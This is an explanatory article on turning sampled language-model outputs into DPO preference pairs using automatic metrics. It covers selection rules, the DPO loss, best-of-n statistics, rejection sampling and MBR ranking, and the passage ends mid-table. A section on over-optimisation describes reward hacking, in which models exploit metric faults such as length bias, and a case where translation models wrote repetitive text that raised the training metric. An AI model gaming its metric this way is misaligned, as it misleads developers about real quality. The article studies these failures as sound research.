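# Building preference pairs from sampled outputs with a task metric: selection by best, average and extreme score, and the risk of over-optimising the metric

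## From sampled outputs to preference pairs

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many outputs of varying quality. In preference training, a developer takes two outputs for one prompt, marks one as better, and adjusts the model so that outputs like the better one become more probable relative to outputs like the worse one. At first, people chose the better output. Since 2023, it has become common to use an automatic metric instead. A program scores several outputs for each prompt, and the scores determine which two go into the training set and which of the two counts as better.

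This saves a lot of money but creates two problems. Five outputs make ten possible pairs, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. And because no metric measures quality perfectly, training can raise a model's score without improving its writing.

Each output sampled for a prompt is a candidate. A preference pair consists of two candidates for the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The preferred candidate is the winner and the other is the loser, though many papers call them "chosen" and "rejected".

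### The procedure

The developer starts with a set of prompts and a model that can already follow instructions, and samples n candidates from the model for each prompt. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe five candidates per prompt as ordinary practice, though they sampled up to 400 in their own experiments. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, is usually around 0.7 or 0.8. At zero, the candidates would all be the same, leaving nothing to compare.

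A metric then scores each candidate, and the developer uses a selection rule to choose a winner and a loser based on the scores. Most pipelines also discard some candidates or pairs at this stage. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops malformed candidates, pairs with tied scores, and pairs in which one output is over 100 words longer than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on the remaining pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

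Some developers stop there, while others sample new candidates from the updated model, score and pair them, and train again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version with new pairs at every training step. Developers renew the pairs because the model's text gradually drifts away from the text in the old ones, which would leave the model learning from examples of a kind it no longer produces.

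Some candidates can come from models other than the one in training. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, collected translations from six systems and paired the best with the worst. One system supplied about 46% of the losers, so the pairs may partly reflect which system produced a translation as well as how good it is. A candidate can also be part of an output. For software agents that click through web pages, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pairing single actions. When two attempts reach the same page and an automatic checker passes the action in one but fails the action in the other, those actions become the winner and loser. Pairing whole attempts would penalise every step in the losing attempt for one wrong click.

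Suppose a metric scores five candidates for one prompt at 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.39. Their mean, μ, is 0.66, and their standard deviation, σ, is about 0.14. Most published selection rules fall into three families, though papers name them differently.

| Rule | Winner | Loser | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best selection | 0.81 | one of the other four, at random | 0.07, 0.11, 0.15 or 0.42 |
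| Mean selection (one form) | 0.81 | 0.66, the candidate nearest μ | 0.15 |
| Extreme selection | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The score gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Best selection specifies only the winner, and its gap averages 0.19 here. Extreme selection pairs the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one, so it always gives the widest gap available.

Mean selection can use an average in two ways. In the table, the average marks the position in the list from which the developer takes the loser. An average can also replace a candidate's single score, in which case the developer scores each candidate several times, or against several comparison texts, and ranks the candidates by their averages. Both uses can be combined with the other selection rules. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk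 Decoding*, scored each translation by its average similarity to all the sampled translations of the same sentence. In one set-up, they then paired the translation that had the highest average with the one that had the lowest.

The results in this example depend heavily on the outlier score of 0.39. The other four scores lie within 0.15 of one another. Extreme selection always uses the outlier, and best selection uses it one time in four. Mean selection never uses it, but the outlier still affects which candidate is chosen because it lowers the mean. Without it, the mean would be 0.73, the nearest candidate would be the one scoring 0.74, and the gap between the paired scores would shrink from 0.15 to 0.07.

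### Why a metric, and since when

The reason is cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes extra outputs as cheap to generate and human preference labels as expensive to collect. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, one linguist per language pair rated 1,000 translations, which took 10 to 11 hours. Their final data set holds 18,000 source texts with up to six translations each, so rating all of them at that pace would have taken somewhat more than 1,000 hours.

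Developers were pairing a system's own outputs by score before large language models existed. *Tuning As Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) tuned translation systems by training a simple classifier on pairs of translations. *APRO* (Dreyer and Dong, 2015) later described these pairs as a small sample from the system's list of best guesses. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) applied a related idea to neural text generation. It generated candidates, ranked them by similarity to a reference text, and trained the model to make its probabilities follow the ranking. All four training losses it tested helped, with the largest gain from the one based on the candidates' relative order and the smallest from the one that maximised the similarity score.

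In rejection sampling, a related method, developers sample candidate outputs, score them with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), and fine-tune on only the top ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this method through WebGPT and Llama 2. Training on preference pairs also uses information from the lower-scoring output in each pair.

DPO appeared in May 2023, with human labels. By September, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, were sampling 64 candidates per prompt, keeping 8, and labelling the pairs with a model trained on human preferences. By November, Yang and colleagues were building pairs without human labels or reference translations, although their similarity metric was itself a trained model.

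The practice has since spread beyond translation and chat. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) applies it to clinical summaries. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert reports that most DPO now uses preferences labelled by a strong model. He lists several recent model families with a DPO stage, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 from late 2025; the Nemotron data included scores from a reward model. He is lukewarm about DPO at the frontier because he thinks it produces a solid model, but laboratories with more engineers get better peak performance from other methods.

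### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with an objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The model that solves this problem exactly has a known form,

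$$
\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},
$$

where r(x, y) is the reward of output y for prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over all possible outputs. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the model, as β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, makes the chance that one output beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a set of pairs:

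$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

D is the set of preference pairs and 𝔼 is the average over it; x is the prompt, y_w the winner and y_l the loser. The model in training is π_θ, with parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to output y after prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the ratio ρ_θ(y) compares an output's current probability with its probability before training. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In papers it is written σ, the same letter as the standard deviation. Lowering the loss raises the winner's ratio relative to the loser's, but the effect on each probability separately is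 less simple.

β controls how far the model can move from the reference model, with higher values keeping it closer. Liu and colleagues note that as β goes to zero, the exact solution puts all probability on the output with the highest reward, and as β grows without bound, it approaches the reference model. They say β should reflect trust in the reward model and be set low only when that model is accurate.

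Training uses the metric's scores only to choose which candidate is y_w and which is y_l, and the scores do not appear in this loss. In the example, the pair scored 0.81 and 0.66 has a gap of 0.15, and the pair scored 0.81 and 0.39 has a gap of 0.42. At the first training step, π_θ equals π_ref, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the loss for both pairs is log 2, about 0.693. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the parameter change, also gives both pairs the same weight of one half. A pair scored 0.701 and 0.700 would start with the same loss and weight.

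In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) state as a formal proposition that if the candidates, the models, β and a deterministic ranking rule for building pairs are fixed, the scoring rule affects the DPO loss and its gradient only through the resulting pairs. Two metrics that rank the candidates in the same order therefore give the same training.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the gap between two rewards. If the metric scores were those rewards, a gap of 0.42 would mean that the winner wins 60% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.15 would mean 54%. The votes of many human labellers would split at rates like these, so the data would reflect the size of the gap. A pair built from metric scores gets one fixed label, as though the winner won every time. Standard DPO has no term for the size of the gap, but some variants do. Offset DPO, which Lambert includes in his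 survey of alternatives, requires the winner to lead by a margin that depends on the strength of the preference.

The metric therefore influences the model only through the selection rule, and that influence can be large. On a design task with both a feasibility and a mass requirement, Cieślak and Łubiński built 4,000 pairs in several ways from the same candidates and the same two scores. Ranking candidates by the plain sum of the scores produced a model that met both requirements in 13% of its outputs. Using feasibility as a gate and then ranking by mass raised this to 31%. They also tuned a weighting of the scores to pick the single best candidate, but pairs built with that weighting produced a model that reached 26%, so a good way to find the best output is not automatically a good way to build pairs.

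### Task metrics and how they err

A task metric is any automatic score of an output. The simplest kind checks a result, such as whether a program passes its unit tests, a mathematical answer matches the key, or an agent's action passes a guardrail. These checks are easy to run and hard to dispute where they apply. But tests cover only some inputs, a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, and a right answer in the wrong format can fail. The checks also produce many ties, and when all five candidates pass, the developer can't form a preference pair.

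Overlap metrics compare an output with a human-written reference. BLEU, the old standard in translation, counts shared word sequences, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. These metrics tend to give low scores to good text that uses different words from the reference. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, a sentence has many valid translations, and a reference contains only one of them.

Learned metrics are meant to fix this by training a network on human judgements. BLEURT and COMET are examples for translation, and reward models do the same for general text. They can handle paraphrase, but they are wrong fairly often, especially when comparing outputs of similar quality. The model that labelled pairs for Liu and colleagues agreed with human preferences 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on assistant dialogue, where chance is 50%. Agrawal and colleagues had linguists rate translations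 from five strong systems, then measured how often the translation a metric scored highest also had the linguist's top rating. For the ensemble they later used, the figure was 47% for English to German and 49% for Chinese to English. The linguists often gave several translations the same top rating, and the published counts imply that a random choice would have succeeded about 26% and 39% of the time, so the Chinese result is not far above chance. With only one linguist per language pair, some of the disagreement may be personal taste, though probably not all of it.

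The fourth kind is a language model acting as judge, either comparing two outputs or grading one against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Judges can score almost anything, including essays and advice, for which no test or reference exists. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses one to label pairs during training. Judges are known to be swayed by surface features, of which length is the best documented. The 100-word limit in the *Bootstrapping* pipeline looks like a precaution against this. So does the length-controlled win rate that Xiao and colleagues report, which corrects a judge's verdicts for the length of the answers. The order of presentation can also affect verdicts, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the two outputs at random when they trained their labelling model.

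One simple model covers all four kinds. Write each candidate's score as

s = q + e,

where q is the quality that the developer cares about and e is the metric's error. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which trains a rubric-based judge, uses the same form in its theory, with a true value plus a disturbance for each of two outputs. The score gap of a pair then splits in two as well:

s_w − s_l = (q_w − q_l) + (e_w − e_l).

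A wide gap between two scores may come from a difference in quality, a difference in metric error, or both, and the scores alone cannot separate them. Suppose the candidate at 0.81 has a quality of 0.72 and an error of +0.09, while the one at 0.74 has a quality of 0.76 and an error of −0.02. The metric then ranks these two in the wrong order, and DPO will train the model towards the worse output as strongly as if the order were right. For the candidate at 0.39 to be the best of the five, the error would have to be very large. This can happen when an answer-checker cannot parse a correct answer, for example, but it should be rare with most metrics.

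The metric's error is part noise and part bias. Noise would change if the metric ran again or if another judge of the same type scored the outputs, and it pushes different pairs in different directions. Bias, such as extra credit for every long answer, pushes all pairs the same way, so a model can learn it.

### Overfitting, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Training on such pairs can fail in more than one way, and a developer cannot tell the failures apart from the training loss. In ordinary overfitting, the model fits the particular pairs in its training set, and the improvement does not carry over to new prompts. The developer can detect this even with the metric used to build the pairs, by scoring outputs for prompts outside the training set. If the model is overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the score on new prompts stalls or drops.

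Over-optimisation is continuing to train after a higher metric score no longer means higher quality. Unlike in overfitting, the score on new prompts still goes up. What the model has learned is general, but it is partly e and only partly q. More prompts from the same source would help against overfitting but might do nothing here, because every new pair has the same bias. To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs a second measure of quality, either human ratings or a metric that wasn't used to choose the pairs.

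Yang and colleagues' results appear to show a clear case of over-optimising the metric. They built pairs with BLEURT, trained a translation model at several values of β, and then measured BLEURT, COMET and BLEU on a separate test set. At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5, while COMET fell from 77.0 to 71.3 and BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9. At β = 0.7, BLEURT rose less, to 63.3, but COMET rose to 77.7 and BLEU stayed at 16.4. The low-β models tended to write repetitive text, which sharply lowered BLEU and COMET scores but evidently not BLEURT scores. No human rated these translations, so the evidence that they got worse is the fall in two metrics and the repetition itself, which few readers would consider an improvement.

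It is often hard to tell whether a result reflects overfitting or over-optimisation of the metric. Xiao and colleagues compared 21 kinds of pair and found that extreme selection gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They suspected overfitting. However, they built the pairs with a reward model and evaluated the trained models with a different automatic judge, so over-optimising the reward model would have produced the same pattern. Only by scoring the trained models' outputs on new prompts with the original reward model could one distinguish between the two explanations.

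Reward hacking is a narrower term than over-optimisation. It means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the metric instead of doing the task better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names response length and style as the usual shortcuts in both DPO and reinforcement learning. The model need not intend to exploit the metric. If the metric overrates long answers, longer candidates win more pairs than they should, and training on those pairs makes long answers more likely. Over-optimisation can also arise without an identifiable trick, through many small errors that each slightly favour the winner.

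## Choosing the highest-scoring output as the winner

Best selection always takes the highest-scoring candidate as the winner, so the developer's main decision is how many candidates to sample. Sampling more candidates raises the winner's average score, but the gain from each extra candidate shrinks quickly.

### How the top score grows with n

If no two outputs have the same score, the best of n candidates outscores, on average, n/(n+1) of everything the model might write for that prompt. This fraction is 83% for n = 5 and 99.5% for n = 200. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) proves that ties can only lower this fraction.

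How far the winner's score lies above the average depends on the distribution of scores. Suppose the scores of all the outputs a model could write for a prompt follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected top score is then μ + e_n σ, where

$$
e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz .
$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z. The factor Φ(z)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 candidates all score below z, and the factor n is there because any of the n candidates could score highest.

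| n | Expected top score above μ | Approximation σ√(2 log n) | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.79σ | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ | 1.84 |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 3.26σ | 4.30 |

Going from 5 candidates to 16 raises the expected top score by about 0.6σ, while going from 16 to 200 adds only about 1σ more. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) calculates that going from 8 candidates to 1,024 multiplies e_n by just 2.3. *Whether or Where?* (2026) likewise states that, with normal tails, each further unit of score multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor that grows as the top score rises.

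A better metric can therefore improve the expected quality of the winner far more than sampling more candidates. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares a metric that ranks two outputs correctly 79.4% of the time with one that does so 61.5% of the time. The weaker metric would need 907 candidates to match the expected quality of the better metric's pick from 8. The calculation assumes normal distributions, and the accompanying simulation checks the formulas, not whether they fit real systems.

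The approximation in the third column is common because it is easy to compute, but it overestimates the expected maximum, by half a standard deviation at n = 200. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof that it is an upper bound. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) subtracts a correction term, which gives 2.61σ at n = 200. This is the top score's most likely value, and its average is slightly higher.

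Real scores are only roughly normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts against the normal curve and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. Since the top score comes from the upper tail, the table gives a rough idea of how returns diminish, but shouldn't be used to predict a particular score.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves from the original model

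Sampling n outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one is the same as sampling once from a new distribution that favours high-scoring outputs. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that its KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value.

The formula comes from ranks. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output, and suppose that no output is likely enough to turn up twice. The original model then produces every value of u equally often, while the best of n has density n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

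$$
\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.
$$

The bound is the same for any metric, whether excellent or useless. At n = 5 the bound is 0.81, so a selected output is typically about 2.2 times as probable under best-of-5 as under the original model. At n = 200 the bound is 4.30, and a selected output is typically about 74 times as probable.

The true divergence can be much lower than the formula gives when a model often produces the same output. In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the good one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. They found the formula similarly loose for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where one answer has most of the probability.

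All of this describes the sampling rule, not a model later trained with DPO. Fine-tuning on the winners alone trains a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution. DPO instead raises the probability of winners relative to losers, without trying to match that distribution, and how far the model moves from the original depends on β, the length of training and the losers. A model trained on best-of-5 pairs could have a divergence well above 0.81, so the developer would have to measure it.

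### Which candidate should lose

The simplest way to choose the loser is to pick one of the remaining candidates at random. With normally distributed scores and n = 5, the winner then leads the loser by 1.45σ on average. This is more than the 1.16σ in the table because removing the best candidate leaves four that score slightly below μ on average.

A developer could instead use the model's default output, the one it would normally give a user, as the loser. Each pair then compares what the user would have received with something the metric rates higher, though sometimes the default has the higher score. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time, counting ties as half. With five candidates and no tied scores, the default would score highest for about one prompt in six, and the developer would have to drop those pairs or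 swap their labels. If the metric often gives equal scores, the default may seldom win outright, but ties yield no pairs either. The bound doesn't cover a default generated at temperature zero, because that output is not a random sample.

The winner can also be paired with every other candidate. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each of 450 mathematical problems, prompting for a different strategy each time. They paired the best solution with each of the other seven and left out the remaining 21 possible pairs, reasoning that a pair without the best solution trains the model to rank two strategies when it should use neither.

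Training increased how often the seven base models chose the best strategy, from 35–46% to 68–78%. Because the comparison is with the base models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the losers. The argument is also weaker for ordinary samples from one prompt, where the second-best candidate may be nearly as good as the best. One candidate wins all seven pairs, so if a faulty output happens to score highest, every pair has a faulty winner.

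### Statistical rejection sampling

Best selection puts complete trust in the top score. The method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 gives high scorers a better chance of selection but leaves some room for the others. It works as follows:

1. Sample 64 candidates and score each one.
2. Find the highest score, r_max, among the candidates still in the pool.
3. Accept each candidate in the pool with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its own score, and take the accepted ones out.
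4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted candidates.
5. Pair the eight at random and let the metric decide which candidate wins each pair.

With β = 0.5, their usual setting, the top candidate is certain to be accepted. A candidate half a point below has a 37% chance of being accepted on that pass, and one two points below has a 2% chance. At β = 0 the method keeps the eight highest scorers, and with a very large β it accepts almost any candidate.

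The acceptance formula comes from the objective behind DPO. The exact solution to that objective multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. The candidates are sampled with their original probabilities, so accepting each one with a probability proportional to e^(r/β) produces samples from the solution. Liu and colleagues argue that the best pairs for learning this distribution are sampled from it. They set this β separately from the corresponding parameter in the training loss, for which they used 0.05.

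Of the four β values tested on summaries of Reddit posts (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the model that had labelled the pairs. Keeping only the top scorers (β = 0) was therefore worse even by the metric that chose them. When a separate language model judged the outputs, rejection sampling raised the win rate from 69.0% to 71.9% on summaries and from 39.6% to 41.0% on assistant dialogue, compared with training on unfiltered candidates.

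Human raters also preferred the rejection-sampling model. Shown summaries from three models, they chose its summary 48% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained directly on human-labelled pairs and 10% for the unfiltered model. All three automatic measures, however, had ranked the unfiltered model above the one trained on human-labelled pairs. On dialogue, raters chose the rejection-sampling model 31% of the time and the unfiltered model 22%.

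Liu and colleagues also tested a tournament, in which the higher scorer of each pair is then paired with another winner. With 64 unfiltered candidates, a tournament produces 63 pairs, compared with 32 from random pairing, and the top candidate wins six of them. The win rate measured by the judge rose from 68.8% with random pairing to 71.1% with the tournament, though some of this gain may come from having twice as many pairs. After rejection sampling, a tournament among the eight remaining candidates raised the win rate measured by the labelling model by one point but left the judge's measure about the same.

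In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the acceptance rule to pairs. For each prompt, they form every possible pair from six candidates and accept each pair with probability exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β_rs), where Δ is the pair's score gap and Δ_max is the widest gap for that prompt. β_rs controls how strict the filter is, and when it is near zero, only pairs with the widest gap are accepted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose tools for a simulated online shop and to reason at length only when a request needed it. The score is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for long reasoning.

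The results favour strict selection. As β_rs fell from 1 to nearly 0, the training set shrank from 96,000 pairs to 12,000 while accuracy rose from 84.1% to 90.0%. The three strictest settings scored within a percentage point of one another, which could be chance on a test set of 2,510 tool calls, but the rise from the loosest setting is too large to be chance.

Liu and colleagues found that a moderate β worked best. The difference from Ge and colleagues' result probably comes from the metrics, since a learned model that misjudges about a quarter of summary pairs deserves less trust than a check on whether a tool call is right. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' advice. However, the two studies also differ in task, model and filtering rule, and Ge and colleagues tested only one model in one synthetic domain.

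### Deciding when to stop sampling

Drawing a fixed number of candidates for every prompt wastes samples on prompts where all the candidates score alike. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the first 20 samples of a 100-sample budget to estimate the mean and spread of the upper tail and predict how high the top score would go with more samples. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, update their estimate after every candidate and stop when another one no longer seems worth generating.

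The rule is easiest to see when the score distribution is known. Let c be the cost of one more sample, in units of score. The developer should stop once the best score so far reaches the level r* at which the expected improvement from another sample equals the cost:

$$
c=\int_{r^*}^{\infty}(y-r^*)\,f(y)\,dy ,
$$

where f is the density of the scores. For normal scores with σ = 1 and c = 0.1, r* lies 0.9 above the mean, and reaching it takes between five and six samples on average.

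In practice the distribution is unknown, so BEACON starts with three candidates and estimates μ and σ from them. It then uses a precomputed table to find the expected gain from continuing, and samples again if that gain exceeds c. The search runs longer when scores are widely spread and ends sooner when the top score is far above the mean. BEACON replaces extremely low scores with the current mean so that a very bad output does not distort the estimates.

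On math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, BEACON used an average of 6.5 candidates, compared with 32 for ordinary best-of-n. BEACON's accuracy was 54.0% and best-of-n's was 55.2%, a difference of very few problems because the test contained only 120.

Wan and colleagues also used BEACON to build DPO pairs over seven rounds of training, taking the top and bottom scorers for each prompt. They report accuracy comparable to that from a fixed 16 candidates, and the number of samples needed fell as training went on. However, the fixed-sample pipeline ranked candidates by a reward model alone, while the BEACON pipeline also used answer correctness, so the trial can't show that stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy. The stopping rule is also based only on how much higher the top score might go, not on whether more sampling might find a more useful loser.

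### Pass/fail metrics and ties

A unit test or answer key gives each candidate a 1 or a 0, so candidates often tie for the top score. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but after the first pass, more samples can't raise the top score. If each of n candidates passes with probability p, the chance of getting both a pass and a fail, which a usable pair requires, is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.9 this is 41% with 5 candidates and 96% with 30. At p = 0.99 it is only 26% even with 30, so most prompts that the model has nearly mastered drop out of training.

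In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, an early and influential example, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and split them into correct and incorrect by the final answer. They made ten pairs per problem by going down both lists together, matching a correct solution with an incorrect one each time and returning to the top of any list that ran out. With 27 correct solutions and 3 incorrect ones, each incorrect one would appear in three or four pairs. They added the human-written solution to the correct list so that it was never empty, and skipped problems with no incorrect solutions. In the third and fourth rounds they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get more incorrect solutions.

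Accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh pairs from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. The test and the training pairs both judged an output by whether its answer matched the correct number. For school arithmetic, that check is close to what a developer wants, but neither training nor testing checked the reasoning.

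Pang and colleagues also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards giving the winner a high probability. Without it, one round of training on the same pairs reached only 61.8% accuracy, and the winners became less probable during training. Ge and colleagues used the same term in Ada-RS and found a larger difference, with 63.8% accuracy without it and 89.2% with it. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes the same loop of sampling, pairing and retraining as a way to improve reasoning, where either the current model or a stronger teacher generates the candidates.

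When a developer picks winners at random from the passing candidates, every correct solution is equally likely to win. The model then learns a preference for length or style only if passing and failing candidates differ in them. If a tie-break always picks the shorter of two correct outputs, the model also learns to be brief, whether or not brevity improves the answer.

Ada-RS deliberately penalises long reasoning when scoring candidates. The penalty is 0.01 per sentence of reasoning, multiplied by the share of candidates that got the prompt right. Twenty sentences lower the score by 0.2 on a prompt that every candidate solves and by 0.1 on one that half of them solve. A correct candidate still beats a wrong one unless its reasoning exceeds 100 sentences. In one setting, training reduced the share of requests on which the model reasoned from 100% to 6%. Under plain DPO, a simpler rule that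 preferred correct outputs and then shorter ones did not change how often the model reasoned.

Preference pairs can also favour longer outputs by accident, and repeated rounds strengthen this bias because each round's candidates come from a model that has already learned it. *AIPO* (2024) found that iterative training on synthetic pairs improved performance but made the model exploit length more.

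Breaking ties by choosing the model's most probable passing output would mostly reinforce what the model already does. Beirami and colleagues calculated that, with likelihood itself as the score, the best-of-n distribution stays much closer to the original model on predictable prompts than the general bound suggests. On more open prompts, this tie-break would favour the usual solution over a rarer one that is just as correct. Choosing the least probable passing output would do the opposite, but might also select more answers that were right by luck.

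A graded score can also separate outputs that tie under pass/fail. Mohsin and colleagues had a language model grade correctness, efficiency and coherence, so that a sound solution with one arithmetic slip scores about 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. This makes more pairs usable but introduces the judge's errors.

Wan and colleagues' blend of correctness and reward-model score can also select a wrong answer as the winner over a right one. It doubles a positive score if the answer is right and halves it if the answer is wrong. A wrong answer that the reward model scores at 3 therefore ends up with 1.5, while a right answer scored at 0.5 ends up with only 1.

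## Selecting by an average

Selecting the best candidate relies on a single score for each one, so one lucky or mistaken score can decide the winner. Averaging can make the choice more stable, but "mean selection" can refer to four different procedures.

| What the developer averages | What the average estimates | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate's similarity to each of the others | How close it is to what the model usually writes for this prompt | There is no reference, and the model's mistakes differ from sample to sample |
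| Repeated scores of one candidate, or results of repeated runs | The long-run score or success rate | Scores or results vary between attempts |
| All the candidates' scores, to find the candidate nearest μ | The score of a typical output | A few candidates have freak scores |
| All the candidates' scores, to split the pool at the mean or median | A dividing line between better and worse outputs | The developer wants to use most of the pool |

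Averaging can change how the candidates rank only when the values averaged are similarities or repeated scores. A developer can also combine different metrics. For example, *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) selects data on which several evaluators agree.

### Minimum Bayes risk scoring

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scoring comes from decision theory, where it means choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. For text, it means choosing the output with the highest expected similarity to the other outputs the model might have written. Each candidate's score is

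$$
S(y_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}U(y_i,y_j),
$$

where U is a metric that normally compares an output with a human reference. Here each candidate y_j takes the place of the reference. Because the candidates are samples from the model, common kinds of output turn up often among them and count for more in the average. The sum includes each candidate's comparison with itself, but leaving that out doesn't change the ranking as long as every perfect match gets the same score.

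Take the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb vier", which means that the train leaves at half past three. Suppose the model produces these three translations, with invented similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at half past three. | 0.9 to B, 0.8 to C | 0.85 |
| B: The train departs at half past three. | 0.9 to A, 0.7 to C | 0.80 |
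| C: The train leaves at half past two. | 0.8 to A, 0.7 to B | 0.75 |

A has the highest mean and C the lowest. Pairing them gives a good training example, since C has the wrong time. If the German had been "halb drei", which means half past two, the same translations would get the same scores, because the metric compares them with one another and not with the German. A would still be preferred to C, but A would be wrong and C would be the only correct candidate, so DPO would train the model away from the right time.

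A candidate scores well under MBR when it is similar to many of the other samples. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the selected output as the medoid, the most central member of a set. The medoid need not be the most probable output. A model may spread one meaning over a hundred rare phrasings, and those that are sampled raise each other's MBR scores.

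If U is 1 when two outputs give the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the average is the answer's share of the votes, and MBR becomes a majority vote. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. If its mistakes are spread over twenty wrong answers, the correct answer will usually get the most votes. But if every mistake is the same wrong answer, that answer wins about 73% of the time with 9 candidates and 88% with 33, so sampling more candidates makes the result worse. *GLaPE* (2024), a study of how to evaluate prompts without correct answers, reports an actual case in which a wrong answer got 70% of the votes.

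### Yang and colleagues' translation experiments

MBR compares every ordered pair of candidates, which takes 56 comparisons for 8 candidates and 992 for 32. Yang and colleagues wanted to make these comparisons only during training, so that the model could then produce translations of similar quality in a single pass.

The experiments used BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, two multilingual models with 7.1 billion parameters, the second of which had extra training in translation. The source sentences came from older test sets. For each sentence, 8, 16 or 32 translations were sampled and ranked by MBR with BLEURT as the similarity metric.

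They then compared four ways of making pairs from the ranked list. The scores below are BLEURT on Chinese-to-English news, where BLOOMZ scored 59.6 before training.

| Pairing scheme | Pairs per sentence | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst: top rank with bottom rank | 1 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best–middle–worst: top with middle, middle with bottom | 2 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
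| Consecutive ranks: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on | 7, 15 or 31 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
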